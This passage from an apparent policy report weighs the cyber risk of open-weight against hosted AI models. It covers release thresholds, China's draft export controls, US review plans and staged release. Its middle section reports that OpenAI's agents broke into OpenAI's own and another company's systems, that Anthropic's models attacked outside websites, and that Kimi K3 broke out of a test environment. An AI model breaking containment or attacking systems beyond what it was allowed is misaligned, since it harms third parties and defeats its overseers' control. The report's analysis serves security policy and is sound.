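Releasing an open model can raise r for everyone. In the browser-exploit example, suppose a developer releases a stronger open model and r rises from 0.3 to 0.9. The net reduction from hosted safeguards falls from 0.58 to 0.15, even though no provider has changed its classifiers. If an equally strong open model were already available, the new one would barely raise r.

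The first release at a new level of skill therefore matters most. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that GLM-5.2 was such a release. He estimates that someone could run it privately on eight high-end NVIDIA chips, and expects criminals to start selling access to models like it. But Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that in the summer of 2026 open-weight models had not yet reached the level of Mythos and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had made very large leaps in exploiting software. That is a reason to be less alarmed about GLM-5.2 in particular.

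Reassurance based on a weak benchmark result can go out of date quickly. In August, *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that people might be more alarmed than the threat warranted, because Kimi K3 had done poorly on ExploitBench. In September, Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3 had done much better on the same benchmark.

As with the jailbreak severity scale, the baseline moves, so each release in a series can add little while attackers' tools improve a lot overall. A regulator could account for this by also comparing each new model with what was available a year earlier.

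### When the provider is the risk

Hosted services create their own risks, most obviously to data. A company that sends its documents to a provider has to trust the provider's staff, security and retention rules, and the July letter points out that intruders can breach closed systems too. A local model removes that exposure but makes the company responsible for securing the machine. A large bank may do this better than a provider would, but a small clinic probably won't.

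Some companies choose an option between running a model locally and using its developer's service. Airbnb says it runs its few Chinese models only through approved US service providers, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Its data therefore goes to a host it has chosen, not to the model's developer. Uren reports that DoorDash told congressional investigators it treats a model's inputs, outputs and proposed actions as untrusted. This precaution is also sensible for hosted models.

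Users can also lose access to hosted models. Fable 5 was offline for 19 days in June, and Z.ai released GLM-5.2 one day after the US government restricted Fable 5, as *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* notes. In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest frontier models, according to ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official disputed this, saying the White House does not approve private companies' releases. Whichever account is correct, a foreign company could reasonably worry about losing access.

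The break-in at Hugging Face raised a third worry, that providers' own agents may attack other people. Brockman writes that OpenAI's agents broke into both OpenAI's own research systems and another company's production systems, and that OpenAI had underestimated what its models could do. OpenAI (2026) says none of the models involved in the break-in was one it planned to release soon. Anthropic has also reported that its models attacked outside websites.

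These incidents are good reasons to doubt that closed developers are safe by default. They are weaker evidence about hosted access, because the agents were running in the companies' own tests and not in customers' accounts. Developers of open-weight models need to run similar tests. Ding and Anderson report that Kimi K3 broke out of a testing environment at AISI, although it didn't try to attack anyone else. Publishing the weights of such a model would let many more people run it, some with weaker containment than a large laboratory has.

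### China's draft export controls

Governments have only begun to write rules for open weights. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control list. Of these, 23 are in AI, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be banned from export and the other 26 would need a licence. Exporters had to start registering transfers immediately, before the rules were final.

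The ban covers AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. A commerce ministry spokesperson said one concern was systems that can write and modify malicious code by themselves, according to Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety*.

Large general-purpose models would fall under the licensing rules instead. The draft sets three thresholds: 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in training, two trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten on measures such as performance or usage. ChinaTalk found that no released Chinese model had reached the training threshold by 20 October, while four had passed the parameter threshold, including Kimi K3. However, size is a poor guide to hacking skill. GLM-5.3 has less than half the threshold number of parameters, yet it was better than Kimi K3 at writing exploits. The top-ten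 rule might cover GLM-5.3, but the draft doesn't specify whose rankings count.

The draft would exempt technology that is already public and grant automatic licences for some open-source exports. ChinaTalk warns that the exemption gives developers an incentive to publish large models before the rules take effect, which would leave less time for safety testing.

China's proposed controls would also exempt access through APIs, websites and apps, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The consultation on the proposal ran until 15 November. Exempting hosted access makes sense if the provider monitors its service, since it can still close an account, but does little good otherwise, as the case of the hacker who used DeepSeek's API shows.

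### The US position

The United States has no general ban on open-weight models, and its testing plans focus on closed ones. An executive order of 2 June 2026 told agencies to set up a voluntary review of advanced models before release, according to the Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point. In August, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026) that the plan would leave open models out. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that the review covers closed American models with state-of-the-art cyber abilities, and that open-weight models might be added later if their abilities jump.

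Exempting open-weight models is odd on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more when a model can't be withdrawn afterward. The best argument for the exemption is that closed models had the strongest hacking skills at the time. GLM-5.3 had weakened that argument by the end of August, though a voluntary American review wouldn't have covered its Chinese developer anyway.

The US government has put more effort into discouraging the use of Chinese models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes a mix of procurement bans, measures against distillation and support for American competitors. The Hindustan Times reports that in November officials were considering requiring companies to disclose which Chinese models they use. The congressional report that month recommended building a domestic alternative. Uren supports that idea but finds the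 report's account of the security risks "a bit handwavy".

These policies may reduce American companies' dependence on China. They won't do much to protect a hospital from ransomware, because a criminal can download the same weights regardless of what US companies are allowed to use.

*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) found significant weaknesses in how the EU's AI Act and its code of practice for general-purpose models deal with cyber risk from open weights. For instance, a duty to monitor how people use a model would have little effect when the developer can't see that use.

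### Between open and closed

Several proposals try to keep the benefits of open weights without publishing every dangerous capability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends openness where developers can manage the risks, safety thresholds, and more public investment in resilience. Amodei's testing proposal has a similar aim and would exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities. He accepts that it would have to apply worldwide to work, which requires China's cooperation.

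The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving AI companies the antitrust protection they want for cooperating on security, in exchange for publishing capable open-weight models on a regular schedule. Each model would first have to pass an independent risk evaluation. The models would need to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to publish, and the institute admits that the range of models meeting both conditions may be narrow.

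Staged release, which Z.ai tried with GLM-5.3, gives defenders a head start. Z.ai delayed only the weights, by two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that customers could already use the model through Z.ai's API. The company could still check requests made there. A fixed release date is convenient for the developer, but it doesn't depend on how long repairs take. A developer could instead wait until the owners of the most widely used software had patched the serious flaws its model had found, with a maximum delay so that one slow company couldn't block the release forever.

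Another option is monitored hosting, in which a cloud company puts its own checks around an open-weight model. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released a small open-weight classifier, Shieldstral, that a host could use for this. Customers can still change hosts or move the model to their own servers later.

An attacker can still avoid such a host by running the weights privately, but the largest models need expensive hardware, so many attackers will prefer to rent access. If reputable hosts and the developers' own APIs all checked for misuse, those attackers would have to buy chips, steal an account or pay a criminal service. That would lower d in the displacement model, at least for people without much money or skill.
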